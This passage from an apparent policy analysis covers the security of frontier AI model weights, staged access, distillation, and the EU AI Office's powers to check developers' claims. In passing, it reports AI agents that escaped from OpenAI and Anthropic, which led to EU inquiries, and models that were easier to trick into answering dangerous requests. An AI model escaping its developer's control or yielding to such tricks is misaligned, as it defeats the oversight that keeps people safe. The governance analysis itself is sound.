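The two releases needed different evidence. Anthropic had to trust about 50 organisations with a powerful tool, while OpenAI was about to give a very large number of strangers access and so needed to know that they couldn't reach the functions it had withheld. Astra could spot more security flaws than any OpenAI model then available to the public, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), so the safety of the broad release depended on the restrictions. Such restrictions can weaken between versions. thezvi notes that OpenAI had to adjust what GPT-6.2 would refuse after finding that the new models were easier to trick into answering dangerous requests.

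A smaller case shows more clearly that wider access should depend on responding to the failures already seen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model designed for very long tasks, when given to some employees, failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. The company withdrew access and responded to the failures by turning them into new tests, training the model further and adding monitoring of whole tasks rather than single steps. It then restored limited access.

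### The costs of keeping people out

Defenders outside the first group have to wait. If a restricted model can find flaws in hospital software, a hospital that isn't a partner has to rely on its suppliers being partners. The delay matters because staged access gives defenders only a head start. If open models catch up in four months, as Epoch AI estimates, a programme that admits only selected partners for its first three months leaves everyone else about one month to prepare.

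Government reviews use up some of the same time. A US order of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary review in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. R&D World cites a median gap of 49 days between a leading developer's frontier releases in 2026, so a full review could take more than half the time between releases.

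Outsiders also find it hard to judge how a developer chooses its users. A developer has good reason to start with large technology companies, since fixing a popular browser protects many people at once. But it also has commercial reasons to favour them, and a rejected applicant may not be able to tell which reason applied. Publishing the criteria and the number of refusals would help, and needn't reveal anything useful to an attacker.

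Restrictions on users can also fail. Someone may steal a partner's account or copy the model's abilities through distillation, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the copy may lack the original's safeguards. In an internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for distillation, succeeded 54 percent of the time against Astra with its original protections and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Even without the hidden reasoning, another model can still learn something from the visible answers.

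Staged access doesn't stop someone who steals the weights from using the withheld functions. It may also make theft more attractive, because a criminal group that can't buy the full version of a model has more reason to steal it. A restricted release therefore doesn't justify delaying protection of the weights, and the more a developer withholds from the public, the stronger that protection should be.

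## How outsiders can check a developer's claims

The AI Office gets most of its information about a developer's security from the developer. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to demand more information, send in its own experts and seek fines.

### From the Model Report to a fine

A signatory presents its claims to the AI Office in an unredacted Model Report. The report must justify any alternative measure and include any outside security reviews the developer has. Appendix 4 lists such reviews only "as appropriate", so the Office may have just the developer's own description. Developers file through EU SEND, which the European Commission says ensures confidentiality and integrity.

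If the report leaves questions unanswered, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must include its purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the legal news service Mondaq. The Office could therefore ask for the test results behind a one-paragraph justification of a substitute.

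If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the detailed rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on access to models, independent experts and confidential information. The European Commission's regulation allows access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, or through other technical means, "including source code".

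These tools are suited to checking what a model can do. An evaluator with API access can test whether the model helps with a cyberattack, but not whether an engineer could copy its weights to a portable drive. The serving software's source code would reveal more, but not who can enter the data centre. Mondaq also describes a power to inspect premises and interview people, but that power covers certain AI systems built on a model, not the model itself. The Office therefore seems to rely more on documents when it checks security than when it checks capabilities.

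Before August, the Commission couldn't insist on access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that by May 2026 OpenAI had offered it access to a cyber model, but Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings about it. The Commission has since begun building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

It can also order a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million.

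A large maximum fine deters little if the developer doesn't expect anyone to discover the breach. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company with a turnover of €20 billion saves €200 million by using an inadequate substitute, and the maximum fine is €600 million. If the company considers only money, it should use the substitute unless the chance of a maximum fine exceeds one in three. An order to withdraw a leading model could cost the company much more than the fine.

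The Commission would also have to prove its case. The Code is voluntary, so a fine over a substitute control that failed would presumably have to be based on the AI Act's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity, which the Act does not define. According to Mondaq, the breach of the Act must also be intentional or negligent. A developer that explained its substitute fully and tested it honestly would have a reasonable defence even if a thief later got past it.

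### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first requests for information about three weeks after its powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, gives the date as Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That date fits the Commission's statements, which establish the week but not the day. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

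Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described its questions to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, and how they stop humans or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with security advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release.

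Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 others received questions on copyright. The spokesman's figure of more than 30 companies probably covers both groups. In an interview with the German news agency dpa (2026), she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients. Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* also lists Google, but doesn't attribute this to her. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some developers it was already in close contact with, so a company's absence from the list is weak evidence about its security.

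Lawyers and journalists describe the requests as binding, although Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies must answer but risk a fine for not answering only after a second request, while Mondaq suggests that ignoring any request could lead to a fine. Every company replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, so nobody has had to settle the point.

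On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. It asked how many incidents there were, which models caused them, what happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, a developer can answer truthfully and still leave out an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

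In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people as saying that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any proceedings could depend on whether the AI Act applies to a model that a company is testing internally. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about this. The Act exempts research activities, but Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A broad exemption would also make it harder to enforce signatories' promise to protect model weights from theft in the months before release, when the weights can be most valuable.

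### What each kind of evidence can show

A regulator can ask for several kinds of evidence about a control, and each has a different weakness.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | The developer has a control that addresses the objective | The real systems may differ from the description |
| Attack exercise | A team of known skill can or can't get in | Covers only the methods the team tried |
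| Bug bounty | Outsiders can find flaws in systems they can reach | A lack of reports may mean that nobody looked hard |
| Personnel test | Staff resist or report a staged approach | Samples are small, and staff may recognise the test |
| Continuous monitoring | A control is still working today | Misses activity that the tools don't record |

If a developer requires two people to approve any access to the weights, a document review can confirm that the rule exists and covers the right systems, but not that approvers check requests carefully. In an attack exercise, a tester with a stolen account could ask a busy colleague for approval late on a Friday. Six months of access logs might show that approvers accepted 900 of 1,000 requests within five seconds, which would suggest that they hardly read them.

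Personnel tests can produce falsely reassuring results. Suppose testers offer staged bribes to 50 employees and all 50 report the offer. By the 3/n rule, up to 6 percent of similar employees might still accept a bribe. If 100 people can reach the weights, that could be six people. A real criminal group could also choose an employee with debts and spend months gaining their trust, which an employer could hardly imitate in a test.

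Bug bounties are cheap and attract people with unusual skills, but a developer can't invite the public into the servers that hold its weights, so a bounty mainly tests the outer systems. The size of the reward also matters, because someone who could sell a serious flaw for $1 million may not report it for $20,000.

### Why a failed attack says little about a state

If a team with the skills of a criminal group can reach the weights in an attack exercise, an intelligence agency can almost certainly reach them too. A failed exercise is harder to interpret. The team probably didn't recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or spend a year looking for an unknown flaw, so its failure provides no evidence about those routes. RAND's catalogue of attack routes includes eight that only state-level operations are likely to use.

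Even on the routes it tried, a criminal-level team's failure to get in is weaker evidence of security against a state than against criminals. In this example, which uses invented figures, a regulator doesn't know whether a developer's defences are weak, moderate or strong. The last column gives the regulator's revised belief after the team fails.

| Defences | Belief before | Chance a criminal group succeeds | Chance a state succeeds | Belief after |
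|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 80% | 99% | 13% |
| Moderate | 40% | 10% | 90% | 56% |
| Strong | 20% | 1% | 20% | 31% |

To get the last column, the regulator multiplies each earlier belief by the chance that the team would fail against defences of that strength, then divides by the total of these products. For weak defences, the product is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, and dividing it by the total of 0.638 gives about 0.13.

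The regulator's estimate of a criminal group's chance of success falls from 36 percent to 16 percent. Its estimate for a state falls only from 80 percent to 69 percent, because the exercise mostly rules out weak defences, and a state would probably defeat moderate ones too. Repeating the exercise with similar teams would make the regulator more confident that the defences aren't weak, but would help it much less in telling whether they are moderate or strong.

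A report on an attack exercise should state the team's skills, how long it had, what access it started with and which methods the developer prohibited. The regulator also needs to know who chose the testers, since a developer that pays for the exercise may prefer an easy one. The AI Office has taken up a similar problem with model evaluators. It held a workshop on their qualifications and independence, which the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes, and sent guidance on outside evaluation with its August requests. Security testers need comparable rules, though their skills are different.

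Employees can supply evidence that none of these methods would produce. An engineer may know that colleagues share a password or that a monitoring tool has been off for weeks. Mätzler reports that the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool and separate channels for complaints and for reports from companies that build on the models.

### Scoring the published frameworks

People outside the AI Office usually have to rely on what companies publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

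Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 companies had already made on each criterion.

The researchers place security under risk treatment and classify protection against theft and self-exfiltration as "containment measures". The median score for risk treatment was 21 percent, and the best-practice score was 54 percent. These figures also cover safeguards against misuse and evidence of a model's safety, so they don't measure security alone.

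The results on oversight are more relevant to whether outsiders can trust a security claim. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard to tell later whether the company kept its commitments. Some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining why.

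Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a published commitment may not match what a company does, that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. The gap between publication and practice could be especially wide for security. A company with excellent defences may describe them vaguely to avoid helping thieves, while another may publish a detailed plan and carry out half of it. Outsiders can use the scores to find promises too vague to check, but not to rank companies by how hard their weights are to steal.

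The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than the frameworks, using 33 indicators across six areas of company practice. It can show where a company's conduct differs from its policy, though Stelling and colleagues argue that their narrower study examines the frameworks in more detail.

### Disclosure laws in the United States

American state law relies more on publication than the Code does. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. The law doesn't prescribe particular controls or require an independent audit, and developers may redact details to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity.

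A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Developers may therefore have a reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that skips a month of checks on access to weights would violate a promise to check every month, but probably not a promise of "regular" checks. Publishing the framework still gives journalists, customers and employees a text to compare with the company's behavior, which a confidential report to the AI Office does not.

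New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it does not set a fixed list of security controls.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would go further by combining disclosure with independent audits and security testing. An audit can compare a company's promises with its systems, which publication alone can't do. But auditors who check a company only against its own framework will have little to test if the framework is vague. The Code's list of objectives would give them more to test.

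### Fixed rules, objectives and skilled inspectors

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined how other dangerous industries handle this choice. It studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including those for nuclear sites, chemical plants and health care, and drew on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The report identified four critical elements: an overseer with enough authority and expertise, clear security requirements, ways to verify compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps.

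Verification is probably the weakest part of the EU's system, which has requirements in the Code and penalties in the AI Act. The strictest option RAND sketches for the United States would include in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports and independent penetration tests, in which the government's own testers try to break in. The AI Office's powers over models do not provide for such regular checks.

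Mitch and colleagues also compare options that would put less pressure on companies. One would make good security a condition of selling AI to the federal government, another would have the industry certify itself, and a third would rely on voluntary cooperation. They rate mandatory government standards highest for security and compliance, but also as the most burdensome option. These ratings are their informed judgement, since nobody has tried any of these systems on frontier AI developers.

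One proposal for mandatory standards is to mix fixed rules with objectives and requirements that depend on risk. Fixed rules are easier to enforce. An inspector with modest training can check whether a developer uses 256-bit encryption, and two inspectors should reach the same answer. Checking an objective, such as whether a new design prevents access to weights during use, requires an understanding of processors, operating systems and the likely attackers. Objectives give developers flexibility, but this is safe only if the regulator employs people who can recognise a bad argument.

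The AI Office has few staff who can check developers' claims. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety when Virkkunen answered a question from a member of the European Parliament. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

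By a rough calculation, the Office could probably read every proposed substitute carefully despite the shortage, but it would have to save attack exercises for the most important ones or hire outside teams. Suppose ten developers each propose five substitutes a year and an expert needs two weeks to review each one. That is 100 weeks of work, or about two full-time people. Having a team of five spend three months attacking each developer's defences would take 150 person-months, or between 12 and 13 people for a year. That is nearly a third of the 40 safety staff.

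The Code's flexibility would work best if the Office reserved its experts for objectives that need judgement and checked routine controls against fixed criteria. A developer could still replace a routine control, but it might reasonably pay for the independent test that the Office would otherwise have to run.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Developers have good reasons to keep security details private. If a company published the limit on its outgoing traffic, a thief would know how slowly to copy the weights. Attackers could use a list of its alternative measures to find where its defences are unusual and perhaps less tested. The Code therefore calls for a public summary only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets developers remove details that would weaken their protections.

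Secrecy can also hide weak controls. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, and they publish their designs so that others can find the flaws. Publishing the design of a confidential computing system helps for the same reason, since outsiders can look for ways to break it before a thief does. Publication works less well for guard rotas and alarm thresholds, which lose much of their value once attackers know them. But a capable intelligence service may learn these details anyway by bribing an employee, so a developer that aims to stop such a service shouldn't rely mainly on secrecy.

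The United States is having a similar argument about the government's review of models before release. De Mooy reports that the White House plans to keep the framework for these reviews secret. She accepts that officials should classify their technical findings and some of their tests, but wants them to publish which capabilities trigger a review, how long a review can last and the outcome of each one. She cites export controls as a precedent, because the government published the encryption strengths and computer performance that required a licence while keeping its assessment methods secret.

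A similar division would suit the Code. A developer could publish its security goal in terms of RAND's classes, the date of its last outside attack exercise, how capable an attacker the testers imitated, and the number of alternative measures it uses. This information would be of very little use to a thief, but customers and researchers could see whether a company that claims it can stop state attackers has ever tested itself against anything stronger than a criminal group. The AI Office would keep the network plans, the test reports and the list of unrepaired flaws.

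Those confidential files also need protection, because the unredacted reports of ten leading developers would be a valuable target for the same intelligence services that want the weights. The Decoder reports that when a journalist asked in May how the Commission would secure its access to models, a spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. EU SEND protects documents on the way to the Office, but someone still has to guard them after they arrive. Inspectors could read the most sensitive files at the developer's premises and take away only their own conclusions.
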